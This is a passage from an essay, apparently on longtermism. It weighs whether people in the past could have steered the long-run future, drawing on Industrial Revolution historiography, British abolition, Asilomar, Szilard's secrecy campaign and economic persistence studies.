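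If Crafts is right, people in 1750 could have influenced where industry began. In the example, a patron who doubled France's yearly chance by paying more people to work on spinning would raise the chance of a French victory from 39 to about 56 per cent. That rise of about 17 percentage points is much larger than the tenth of a point in the running example. The patron would still need a reason to prefer France, and British manufacturers would soon have copied a French machine.

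Robert Allen gives a more deterministic explanation, based on prices. As History Today's *The Industrial Revolution* summarises it, British wages were high, capital and energy were cheap, and the market for manufactured goods was large, so the spinning jenny was worth buying in England but not in France, even if a French inventor had come up with it. History Today calls the argument compelling but too simple, and there is an old objection to its treatment of wages. Arthur Young, who wrote about farming in both countries, thought in 1790 that labour was generally cheapest where wages were highest, because better-paid workers got more done. Crafts also cites a theoretical objection to earlier versions of the argument, that a firm already minimising its costs gains as much from saving a pound's worth of fuel as from saving a pound's worth of labour, so expensive labour alone needn't direct invention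 towards saving labour.

If Allen is right, a planner could have done little to change the course of industrialization. Paris had no coal beneath it, and Britain's high wages depended on decades of trade and urban growth. A French reformer might have built canals to bring fuel to the towns, which would have helped a little. In Allen's account, engineers also kept making machines more efficient until they were profitable in low-wage countries too, so after the first breakthrough the spread of industry hardly depended on anyone's plan.

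Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, puts more weight on ideas. He argues that by the eighteenth century many educated Europeans believed they could improve material life by collecting and sharing useful knowledge, and that Britain was especially good at bringing people who studied nature together with skilled craftsmen. Of the explanations, this one gives someone in 1750 the most to act on. In 1754 a small group in London founded what became the Royal Society of Arts, which offered prizes for practical inventions. In 1761 it advertised one for a machine that could spin six threads at once, a few years before Hargreaves built his jenny. Hargreaves doesn't seem to have needed the prize, and other societies were doing similar work, so the founders may have changed little. But they had used the information available at the time to identify a bottleneck that turned out to matter. Their aim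 was more and better machines, which still fell short of deciding what kind of industrial society would result.

In *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, O'Brien credits Kenneth Pomeranz with being the first to ask why England was not the Yangzi Delta, the rich region around Shanghai. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Pomeranz argued that the two had similar living standards until well into the eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead largely because it had coal close to its industries and land in the Americas to draw on. China's main coalfields were far from the Delta. He estimated that Britain would have needed some 23 million acres of pasture in 1830 to replace American cotton with wool.

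If Britain needed such an unusual combination of advantages, an industrial revolution was less certain than my invented percentages make it look, and without Britain it might have come centuries later. The planner could not have changed where the coal was, but the use of American land depended on conquest and slavery, which were matters of policy. Someone in 1750 had ample reason to oppose slavery and could have done so without knowing anything about cotton mills. No one knows how that would have affected the growth of industry.

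These explanations compete as accounts of why Britain led, but they also concern different stages. *Industrialization* (Crafts, 2014), a later survey, points out the long delay before steam power had much effect on productivity. A country could thus be first to invent an engine decades before the engine changed how most people worked. A planner who missed the invention would still have had time to act, but during those decades would have seen little evidence that the engine would transform the economy rather than remain a useful pump.

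### When British workers gained

Few people dispute that industry eventually made British workers much richer than their ancestors, but historians disagree about how long this took. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that manual workers' wages, adjusted for prices, nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein estimated that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

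Much of the difference comes from what each side counts. Feinstein used a new cost-of-living index, in which prices fell less after the Napoleonic Wars, and allowed for unemployment and for the larger number of children each earner had to support. Allen, whose figures are closer to Feinstein's, found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent, so most of the early gains went to the owners of capital. Wage figures also leave out overcrowding and disease in the new towns, so the optimistic estimates make workers' lives look better than they were.

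If the pessimists are right, and I think they have the stronger case for the years before 1840, then two generations worked in the new economy and gained little from it. That delay doesn't look inevitable the way the spread of spinning machines does. War with France and rapid population growth held wages down, but Parliament could have taxed bread less heavily than it did under the Corn Laws, which kept out cheap foreign grain from 1815 to 1846. A planner in 1750 could not have known these details, though by 1820 anyone could have learned much of this from food prices and wages.

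### The Factory Acts

Laws on factory work are the best evidence that people could change how industry affected them. Parliament passed the first in 1802 to protect apprentices in textile mills. It left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and mill owners largely ignored the law. The Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited older children's hours and appointed four paid inspectors. In 1847 another Act cut the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours.

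The British textile industry kept growing after working hours were shortened, although opponents had warned that the change would ruin the mills and hand the trade to foreigners. So competition did not force every country to treat workers as badly as the harshest one did, at least when the leading producer had a comfortable margin.

It is less clear how much credit the laws deserve. The economist Clark Nardinelli has argued that the proportion of children in textile mills was already falling before 1833, because families were earning more and newer machines needed fewer children. Prussia restricted child labour in 1839 and France in 1841. One possible explanation for several industrial countries passing similar laws within a decade is that industry itself produces the pressure for reform, through crowded towns, newspapers and organised workers. If so, the British campaigners brought the reforms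 forward by some years and affected their details, which mattered a great deal to the children concerned but may have made little difference by 2000. However, France and Prussia already had the British example to follow, and the early French law, which had no paid inspectors, did much less than the British one.

The Acts seem to me to show that people could steer the course of industry once the harms were visible. In terms of the running example, a campaigner in 1832 could be nearly certain which direction was good, so q was close to 1. The campaigner also needed only a majority in one parliament. But the first paid inspectors arrived 62 years after Arkwright opened his mill at Cromford in 1771. Steering of this kind comes after a generation or more has suffered the harm, and it works only on harms that people can later stop, so it can't correct a mistake that is permanent from the start.

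It would also have been little help to a planner in 1750, who could hardly have drafted rules for factories that didn't exist yet. At most, the planner could have strengthened what reformers later relied on, such as parliamentary inquiries and a press free to report them.

### Arguing from one or two cases

Crafts explains the basic difficulty with an equation of the kind that economists use to separate causes:

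Y = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + e

Y is the date of the decisive inventions, the Xs are possible causes such as wages or scientific knowledge, each b measures how much its cause matters, and e stands for everything else, including chance. Because there was only one industrial revolution, historians have only one value of Y and cannot estimate even two of the bs. Some of the bs might have the opposite sign from the one historians expect, so a feature that textbooks list among eighteenth-century Britain's advantages could have held the country back.

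Later industrialisers provide limited evidence about whether industry could have taken another course, because they were copying earlier ones. They do provide some evidence about the kind of society that industry brings. By 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union both had steelworks, power stations and mass education, but their laws and distributions of power were very different. Both systems could evidently use the same machines for decades, though we don't know whether the differences would have lasted for centuries.

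Historians can test narrow counterfactuals more reliably than long ones. They can ask whether a spinning jenny would have paid for itself in France in 1780, and check the answer against French wages and the price of the machine. A longtermist wants to know the answers to a chain of questions: whether a patron's money would have produced a French jenny, whether French mills would have followed, whether France would then have become the leading power, whether it would have used that position differently, and whether the difference would still matter today. A historian who was 80 per cent confident of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 33 per cent confident of the whole chain.

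## Case studies of people who tried to shape the distant future

Unlike the imaginary planner of 1750, real groups have tried to change the direction of their societies, and a few of them left good records. Their attempts are the best test of the claim that an outcome could have gone differently but no small group could have changed it. In each case it helps to ask whether the people involved could foresee the good they did, whether the result depended on them, how long it lasted, and whether they were thinking about the distant future at all. If lasting good has mostly come from people focused on the present, longtermists can't simply claim those successes as precedents.

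### The British campaign against slavery

The campaign against the slave trade is the closest real counterpart to the thought experiment, because it grew in Britain during the same decades as the first cotton mills. People had found slavery troubling long before. Some Roman jurists held that it was contrary to nature, and in the sixteenth century the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled wherever they could. But Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no movement before the eighteenth century that aimed to abolish slavery itself.

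The Quakers, a Christian denomination committed to pacifism and simplicity, were the first group to turn collectively against slaveholding. They had no priesthood that could silence dissenters. Many also lived in northern American colonies where enslaved people were usually 5 or 10 per cent of the population, so they could question slavery without threatening the whole economy. In Barbados, a sugar colony with many Quakers, critics of slavery made no progress. During the 1760s and 1770s, American Quakers made giving up slaves a condition of membership. At first they were concerned with the purity of their own group, and when they asked wealthy London Quakers to lobby Parliament, the Londoners refused. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia, did the most to bring the argument against slavery to people outside the denomination.

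The American Revolution then gave outsiders a reason to listen. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown argues that the Revolution did not cause the antislavery movement but created the conditions for it. Colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament. British writers answered that slaveholders had no business talking about liberty, and colonists blamed British merchants for shipping the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, but both now treated slavery as something people could be blamed for instead of a fact of life, and opposing it became a way to show virtue.

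Outrage still did not lead directly to action. In 1781 the crew of the slave ship Zong threw 133 Africans into the sea, and the owners claimed insurance for them. Mother Jones' *Against All Odds* (2004) tells how Olaudah Equiano, who had himself been enslaved, took a newspaper report of the case to the campaigner Granville Sharp, who hired lawyers and interviewed witnesses. The court treated the case as an insurance dispute, and nobody stood trial for murder. In 1787, four years after the hearings, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to end the trade, and Thomas Clarkson toured the slaving ports to collect evidence. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. In 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire and to pay the slaveholders £20 million.

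In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill draws on Brown's research to argue that moral progress is not automatic, and that slavery could have survived into our own time. Many readers object that industry would have ended slavery eventually. In the best-known economic account, *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped pay for British industry, and that industrialists turned against slavery once it was no longer useful to them.

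In *Econocide*, the historian Seymour Drescher (1977) replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament banned the trade, and that public pressure forced Britain to act against its economic interest. He based his case on overseas trade statistics, which Williams had also used, according to The New York Review of Books. Most specialists now reject the claim that falling profits explain the 1807 ban. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, suggested that it would be a striking coincidence if abolition and industry began in the same country at about the same time for unrelated reasons. Brown thinks the question remains open and that scholars should re-examine it now that they know more about slavery and the Industrial Revolution.

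Industry did not reliably weaken slavery. Between 1800 and 1860 the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 0.9 million to nearly 4 million, largely because of demand for cotton from British and other mills. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he could think of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable. He also doubts that machines or office work would have made it obsolete, since slaveholders have used enslaved people as soldiers, officials and household servants, and for sex. If he had to look for a long-run economic cause, he would look at the growing political power of people rich enough to vote but not to own slaves. Even that growing power did not make abolition inevitable, because the United States gave many such people the vote and kept slavery for decades.

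It is harder to say how contingent all this makes abolition, and Brown himself has put it in different ways. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely, given where the world stood in the eighteenth. He told Asterisk only that abolition across the Americas and today's consensus against slavery were not inevitable, and that he was not calling them unlikely or highly contingent. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and it is all that MacAskill's warning against complacency needs. Thousands of years without an abolition movement show that such movements are rare, but not how likely one was in a rich, literate and quarrelsome empire in the 1780s.

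Brown places most of the contingency in the movement's formation. Once it existed, it lobbied for nearly fifty years and could wait for favourable political changes. The coalition government of 1806 and the reformed Parliament elected in 1832 both helped its cause, although neither came about because of slavery. Suppose, for illustration, that each decade offered a 30 per cent chance of a friendly Parliament. A campaign that gave up after one decade would probably fail, but one that lasted five decades would have an 83 per cent chance of seeing at least one friendly Parliament. So the people who started the campaign probably made more difference than most of those who joined it later.

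Historians also disagree about how much credit any small group deserves. Drescher (1986) argues in *Capitalism and antislavery* that ordinary free people, including working men and women, played a decisive part. Oldfield (1992) answers in *The London Committee and mobilization of public opinion against the slave trade* that the London Committee was central because it shaped opinion and organized petitions to Parliament. Both could be right about different parts of the process. About 390,000 people signed petitions in 1792. A committee of a dozen men could not have created that much public feeling, but the signers needed someone to organize the petitions and set a date for sending them. Enslaved people added to the pressure through the revolution in Haiti from 1791 and a large revolt in Jamaica shortly before the Act of 1833.

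Brown set out to write a history without heroes but came to treat Clarkson as indispensable to the movement that emerged, because at first nobody else imagined a national campaign against the slave trade. Yet Brown says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might have had a different antislavery movement. Clarkson's effect was large for one person, but far too small to decide whether slavery ended.

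The campaigners could know that ending the trade was good without a forecast. In the terms of the running example, their q was close to 1. But they wrongly expected slavery to decline once ships stopped bringing new captives. They then tried rules for milder treatment and a register of enslaved people to prevent smuggling, before they demanded emancipation. They also could not have known that European governments would later cite the suppression of slavery as a reason to colonise Africa.

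The legal change has lasted for two centuries and spread to every country, partly because Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other states to follow. The same campaign in a weaker country would have achieved much less. The campaigners were mostly thinking of people who were suffering at the time, and Clarkson also wanted to make his name. Knowing that industry was coming would not have helped the planner of 1750 bring about this success.

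### The United States Constitution

The men who drafted the U.S. Constitution in 1787 looked ahead, writing in its preamble that it was meant to secure the blessings of liberty "to ourselves and our Posterity". They were also dealing with urgent problems, including war debts, a Congress that could not levy taxes, and an armed revolt of farmers in Massachusetts.

Fifty-five delegates attended the Constitutional Convention, and ratification was close enough for a few people to matter. The Constitution needed the approval of nine of the thirteen states. Massachusetts approved it by 187 votes to 168, so ten delegates at the state's ratifying convention could have defeated it there by changing sides, and without Massachusetts the plan might have failed. A stronger central government would probably have come anyway, because the old one could not pay its debts, but it might have had different rules.

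Those rules have lasted because the framers made them hard to change. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and Americans have passed only 27. The framers gave even stronger protection to each state's equal vote in the Senate, which a state cannot lose without its own consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. California now has nearly 70 times as many as Wyoming, and each still has two senators. The delegates knew they were making a bargain with the small states, but they could not have known how unequal it would become.

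Barring amendments also protected things that a humane planner would have wanted to remove. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment to that clause until then. Some people at the time doubted that anyone should bind later generations at all. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could choose its own.

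Commenters on *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, a 2022 post from the blog Cold Button Issues, offered the US Constitution as an example of long-term thinking that largely worked. One of them added the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, and quoted a remark attributed to Abraham Lincoln that it would settle the fate of "unborn millions to come". That amendment has lasted, but amending the Constitution doesn't guarantee a lasting change. Campaigners against alcohol also won an amendment, and the country repealed it less than 14 years after prohibition began.

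### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

A small group can also greatly influence a new technology while few people work on it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, and he postponed the experiment.

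In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would be postponed. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of the work, issued similar guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow.

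Eleven people had started a worldwide pause, which is about as much influence as any small group could hope for. They had advantages that the planner of 1750 lacked. The technique needed rare skills, the laboratories that had them depended on a few funders, and most of the researchers could read the same journal. The group's effect on the rules themselves is less certain. Worries about the experiments had already reached the public, Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban in 1976, and Congress considered several bills the next year. Without Asilomar, the rules might have been stricter and written by people who knew less about the work.

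The feared epidemic never came, and the National Institutes of Health began to relax the guidelines within a few years. In hindsight, the precautions probably prevented little harm, but they were still reasonable, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down. Part of what the scientists set up survives in the committees that review the safety of this research at American institutions.

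For a longtermist, the most revealing detail is that the organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. They concentrated on whether the next few years of experiments would make people ill. This made agreement easier, but it also meant the meeting did not deal with the uses of the technology most likely to matter in a century.

### Szilard and nuclear secrecy

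Leo Szilard looked further ahead than the biologists and had less success. In 1933, soon after fleeing Germany for London, he realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at every step. After 80 doublings, one neutron would become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. He patented the idea in 1934. The British War Office saw no reason to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936.

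Szilard had not found an element that behaved this way. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and he saw at once that uranium might be the one. From New York, he asked physicists in America and France not to publish measurements of how many neutrons escaped. Enrico Fermi agreed with some reluctance. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it reported about 3.5 neutrons for each atom split, more than enough for a chain reaction. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg had written to the German army about a uranium explosive.

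Szilard had foreseen the danger years before most physicists took it seriously, and his plan needed the cooperation of only a few dozen people. It failed because secrecy requires everyone to comply, and a single published measurement made everyone else's silence almost useless. If ten laboratories each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is only about 35 per cent. At Asilomar, a laboratory that did not comply would have added some risk, but the others' precautions would still have had some value.

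Physicists accepted secrecy in 1940, after war had begun in Europe, and it may have had some effect. Fermi and Szilard found that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and they did not publish the result. In Germany, a measurement on impure graphite made the material look unsuitable, so the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing the American result might have corrected the mistake. It is doubtful that this mattered much, because by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. However, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, inferred from their absence that there was a secret project, and urged Stalin to start one.

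Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, which meant thinking a few years ahead. In 1939 he helped bring the weapon into existence by drafting much of the letter from Albert Einstein that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility. In 1945 he petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan without first warning the country and giving it the chance to surrender. By 1949 the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Hardly anyone has had better foresight about a technology, but it gave Szilard very little control over what happened.

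### Two surveys with opposite conclusions

Four cases are too few to support a general rule. Two surveys cover more cases, but their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

Sentience Institute, which studies how to widen the range of beings whose interests society respects, concludes that small groups of thoughtful people can significantly influence the course of history. It chose events whose causes historians had already analysed, including the First World War, the French Revolution and American environmentalism in the 1960s, and relied on summaries of their work. It judged that the industrial revolution was largely the product of long-term forces. It also thought some kind of radical change in France was fairly likely, though not the path that change took. Certain intellectuals seemed to have affected environmentalism more than luck did. The institute also reviewed research on social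 movements, which finds that they do succeed, but with difficulty and usually only with the support of public opinion or political allies.

Sentience Institute's staff recorded their views before and after the research. *SI Staff Questions (pre and post report) for key issues in history* sets out a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means key actors have no control and 5 means one small group could matter as much as all other factors combined. The staff began with low or medium ratings. Jamie Harris, who wrote the survey, came to give more weight to luck, which makes it harder for anyone to get the result they intend. His editor, Jacy Reese, moved slightly towards thinking that people can change history on purpose. Both shifts were modest, and the institute's own work depends on such deliberate change being possible.

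Some of the best evidence that small groups can change history does little to show that they can steer it. In 1914, a handful of young conspirators killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand because they wanted to free the South Slavs from Austrian rule. Without that killing, the First World War might not have happened. A South Slav state did appear in 1918, after the war had killed millions of people, and it broke up in the 1990s. The conspirators' act made an enormous difference, but no one could have predicted whether its effects would be good.

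*The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* examines how people have fared when they explicitly aimed to benefit the far future. Its first example is Benjamin Franklin, who left money to Boston and Philadelphia that was to earn interest for 200 years before the cities could use all of it. The funds grew to about $5 million in Boston and $2 million in Philadelphia, and most of the money went to a college. The post calls this a failure because almost everything else Franklin did mattered more. It might be fairer to call it a success on a tiny scale, since Franklin intended the benefit, caused it, could reasonably expect it to be good, and made it last for two centuries. In the terms of the running example, m, q and D were all high, but the result was minor because S was small.

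Charitable foundations designed to last for ever can drift from their founders' aims. The Ford Foundation moved to the left within a few decades, and the Ford family distanced itself. Communist revolutionaries accepted terrible immediate harm for the sake of a future classless society, and according to the post, they plausibly killed nearly 100 million people. Religions are the main exception, since several have shaped values and institutions for centuries or millennia. The post concludes that people who helped their descendants were mostly trying to help their contemporaries, children or grandchildren.

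One commenter argued that perpetual foundations could be a good bet even if 99 in 100 achieve nothing, as long as the hundredth succeeds on a huge scale. Another pointed out that investors in new companies can name the successes that paid for the failures, but nobody has yet named a foundation whose success made up for the failure of the others. The first commenter also objected to counting communists as longtermists while leaving out the campaigners who widened the vote or ended slavery, since both groups hoped to help present and future people.

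The same commenter questioned the arithmetic, guessing that people with nearer aims have made 99 per cent of all improvements but also account for 99.9 per cent of all effort. By those guesses, work aimed at the far future produced 1 per cent of the improvements with 0.1 per cent of the effort, which makes it about ten times as productive. Nobody has measured either figure, but this objection shows that counting the longtermists among history's greatest benefactors can't settle how well longtermists do.

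The surveys reach different conclusions mainly because they count different things. The institute includes anyone who changed events, whatever their aim, while the post includes only people whose main aim was to shape the distant future, which excludes the abolitionists and would exclude most of the biologists at Asilomar. Both could be right, since small groups may sometimes change history a great deal and may do so most reliably when they work on a harm they can already see.

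This pattern is less damaging to longtermists than the post's title suggests, because a longtermist can believe that the future matters most and still choose to work on a present danger. The post accepts that working to prevent pandemics and develop AI safely would probably do good, but argues that such projects don't need a longtermist motive. If so, its criticism applies more to how longtermists explain their choices than to the choices themselves.

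### What a charity evaluator might have done about slavery in 1850

People advised to work on visible harms still have to decide how. Mati_Roy (2021), in *What would an entity with GiveWell's decision-making process have recommended*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum to imagine GiveWell, which recommends charities by cost-effectiveness, operating in earlier centuries. One worry was that such an evaluator would have backed better farming and overlooked abolition. Aaron Gertler replied that famines killed millions in a typical decade of the nineteenth century, so farming might not have been a bad choice. He then estimated what the evaluator could have done about slavery in the United States in 1850.

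Gertler put the average price of an enslaved person at $400, or about $14,000 in 2021 money. GiveWell received about $114 million in donations in 2020. A quarter of that, about $28 million, would have bought the freedom of about 2,000 people in a year. Spending the same amount each year for a decade would have freed perhaps 20,000, about 0.5 per cent of those enslaved in the country.

He listed problems with his own estimate. Freed people would have needed transport and help to start new lives. Donors were far poorer, and George Peabody, perhaps the leading philanthropist of the time, gave away only about $200 million in 2021 money in his lifetime. Preventing a death from malaria might have cost less than buying one person's freedom. Another commenter pointed out that before governments banned the slave trade, buying people's freedom would have encouraged traders to capture more people.

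We can compare this plan with political campaigning by counting years of freedom. Emancipation came in 1865, so the 20,000 people whose freedom the evaluator bought during the 1850s would have gained about ten years each on average, or 200,000 years in total. Roughly 4 million people were enslaved by 1860, so a campaign that brought emancipation forward by 18 days would have produced about as much freedom. This estimate ignores deaths, births and the harm from an earlier war, but it shows that even a slight effect on politics could have outweighed the certainty of freeing 20,000 people.

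Nobody in 1850 could have made that comparison, because nobody knew when slavery would end or whether agitation would hasten it. A cautious evaluator might well have preferred the purchases, whose benefits could be counted. Judging would have been even harder in the 1780s, since the campaign that eventually won had no precedent and probably looked likely to fail. Tractability is therefore a problem even for visible harms, because people who know which outcome would be good still have to guess which kind of effort will have an effect.

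### Which attempts people remember

All of these judgements depend on the cases that historians and bloggers happen to choose. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 small groups try to change the future and 20 succeed, a success rate of 2 per cent. If later writers remember 18 of the successes and 49 of the 980 failures, the success rate among remembered groups will be about 27 per cent. People remember disasters as well as triumphs, so selective memory can also make success look rarer than it was. The groups most likely to be forgotten are those that had no noticeable effect, and a planner needs to know how common they were.

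Adding one or two movements would change the impression either survey gives. Eugenicists claimed to act for the sake of future generations, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws they promoted. They had power and were confident about which direction was good, but they were wrong. In the running example, they would have a large m and a q well below 0.5. By contrast, the 1916 law that set up the National Park Service required it to leave the parks "unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations", and the Service has largely done so for more than a century.

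Written constitutions are subject to the same selection bias. The American one is famous partly because it survived. France adopted its first in 1791 and has had more than a dozen since, and the people who wrote them were not obviously less thoughtful than the delegates in Philadelphia.

Participants influence who gets the credit. Clarkson published a history of the abolition campaign in 1808, with a map that drew its forerunners as streams flowing into one river, his own name among them. Thirty years later, the sons of William Wilberforce, the campaign's leader in Parliament, published a life of their father that played down Clarkson's part so unfairly that they later apologised to him. Historians can correct for rivalry between famous men, but they have much less evidence about the people who copied out petitions and left no papers.

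A larger and fairer sample would have to come from a list made before the results were known. A reply in the discussion of *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* suggests scoring political parties' manifestos by their attention to the long-term future, then rating how the parties did in office. That would include the forgotten failures as well as the famous ones, although a party that wins an election is not a small group.

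## Statistical evidence on how long effects last and how well people forecast

Economists have tried to avoid relying on hand-picked cases by comparing many places at once. In what they call persistence studies, they find out where something happened long ago, such as a massacre or the adoption of a tool, and check whether those places still differ from the rest. These studies bear on the claim that no deliberate change would have lasted. A separate and much smaller body of research checks old forecasts against what happened, which bears on the claim that nobody could have told which change was good.

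Most persistence studies fit a simple version of the equation that Crafts could not estimate for the industrial revolution:

outcome today = a + b × past event + effect of controls + e

Each place is one observation, so researchers who compare hundreds of towns have enough data to attempt an estimate. The controls are other features of the place that might explain the difference, such as its climate. The method's main weakness is that b, the estimated effect of the past event, also reflects any cause the controls leave out.

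### The plough and women's work

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested an idea that the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Boserup thought that where men ploughed, women came to work mostly in the home, people came to see this as natural, and the belief outlasted the farming. Ploughing gives men an advantage because it takes upper-body strength and bursts of power to control the animal. Hoe farming is easier to combine with childcare because someone using a hoe can stop and start easily and has no ox to keep away from a small child.

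The researchers matched anthropologists' records of whether 1,265 ethnic groups ploughed before industrialisation to a map of the world's languages, to estimate the share of each country's present population whose ancestors used the plough. They then compared 165 countries, controlling for present income and for the ancestors' climate, soil, large animals, settlement pattern and political organisation. The equation predicts that the share of women in the labour force in 2000 will be 12.4 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors ploughed than in an otherwise similar country where nobody's did. In the average country, about 51 per cent of women were in the labour force. A difference of one standard deviation in plough ancestry, a measure of how much countries typically vary, goes with a gap of 5.85 points. Plough ancestry accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation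 between countries in women's participation.

No list of controls can cover every difference between countries, so Alesina and colleagues also compared people within the same country. In a large international survey, people in districts with more plough ancestry still held less egalitarian views about women, but the difference in women's employment almost vanished. The survey recorded where people lived but not their ethnicity, which may have blurred the comparison. Census data from eight countries did record ethnicity, and showed an employment gap of 4 percentage points between women of plough and non-plough ancestry in the same district. The researchers also studied children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who had grown up under the same laws as their neighbours. Those with plough-using ancestors still held less egalitarian views, and the women were less likely to work. This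 suggests that families pass on part of the effect.

People who already held unequal views about women might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To test this, the researchers compared land suited to wheat, barley and rye, which benefit from ploughing, with land suited to sorghum and millet, which benefit much less. The type of land predicts both who ploughed and how people think about women now, which makes it more likely that the plough had an effect of its own. But to the extent that soil determined who ploughed, people were not free to choose, so the case is less encouraging for a planner.

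The study is weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts without renewal. Many of the groups recorded as ploughing before industry arrived had done so for thousands of years and continued until recently, so each generation could have renewed the norm. The results show that the norm can survive for some time after most people leave farming, but they don't show what would have happened if a community had ploughed for one century and then stopped.

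A gap between countries can also persist while every country changes. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 who were in the labour force rose from 25 to 46 per cent between 1950 and 1970, a bigger change than the whole estimated effect of the plough. Yet when Alesina and colleagues repeated their analysis with data from the 1950s and 1960s, they got similar estimates.

### The slave trades and African incomes

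In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn asked whether the slave trades help explain why some African countries are poorer than others. Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million people across the Atlantic and about 6 million more across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. Shipping records show which ports the captives left from, but many had come from far inland. Nunn estimated their origins from documents such as court files, plantation inventories and notices about runaways, which recorded the ethnicity of 80,656 people in the Atlantic trade alone.

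Among 52 countries, those that lost more people to the slave trade relative to their size had lower incomes in 2000. Slave exports one standard deviation higher are associated with incomes 0.36 to 0.62 standard deviations lower (both on a logarithmic scale), depending on the controls. The controls include the former colonial power, climate, coastline, religion and production of gold, oil and diamonds. Nunn gives the example of a country with the average income of $1,249 a year. If the link is causal, its income would have been about $1,864 with slave exports one standard deviation lower.

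Nunn's evidence suggests that the traders went to more prosperous places, which counts against the possible explanation that they chose places that were already poor. The areas that lost the most people tended to be the most densely populated in 1400, and dense population is a rough sign of prosperity. Traders could obtain more captives there, and they needed organised states to trade with.

Nunn also used each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, reasoning that sugar planters chose the Caribbean for its climate, not because it was near a particular part of Africa. Countries farther from the buyers lost fewer people, and this comparison again linked the trade to lower incomes. But with controls for geography and all 52 countries included, the estimate is so imprecise that its 95 per cent confidence region covers every possible value, positive or negative. The version with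 geographic controls gave a clearly negative range only after Nunn left out the islands and North Africa.

The proposed explanation is that the slave trade destroyed institutions as well as lives. People needed weapons to defend themselves and could get them from Europeans in exchange for captives, so fear of raids led to more raids. Villages that had begun to form larger states turned on one another. Even if this explanation is right, the lasting damage from such an enormous shock doesn't imply that a small reform would have lasting benefits.

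### Medieval pogroms and the 1920s

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns, but not all, accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), compared 325 places with clear records of medieval Jewish settlement and of what happened during the plague. In the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in the towns that had carried out plague pogroms. The Nazi Party won only 2.6 per cent of the national vote in 1928, but its share was 1.5 times as high in those towns as in the others. Residents of the pogrom towns also wrote more letters to an antisemitic newspaper and were more likely to attack synagogues in 1938.

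These results barely changed when Voigtländer and Voth controlled for the economic, geographical and institutional features associated with medieval pogroms. They accept that they can't separate hatred of Jews from hatred of minorities in general, since Jews were the largest minority in both periods.

Their exceptions are probably more useful to a planner than the main result. The link was weaker in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League, in southern cities open to trade, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Most of the other places were small towns where few outsiders settled or married. Some kept the hatred alive with rituals. Deggendorf, in Bavaria, celebrated the 1337 massacre of its Jews every year until 1968. If norms last mainly where people stay put, a norm introduced today in a large and mobile society would probably fade faster.

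### Kelly's objection

All three studies compare places, and places near one another tend to be alike. The economist Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argues that this can make two unrelated things look connected. Rich towns usually have rich neighbours, so a map on which height represents income would show broad hills and valleys. A map of medieval heresy trials would have its own. When the two maps are overlaid, hills on one will often line up with hills, or with valleys, on the other by chance.

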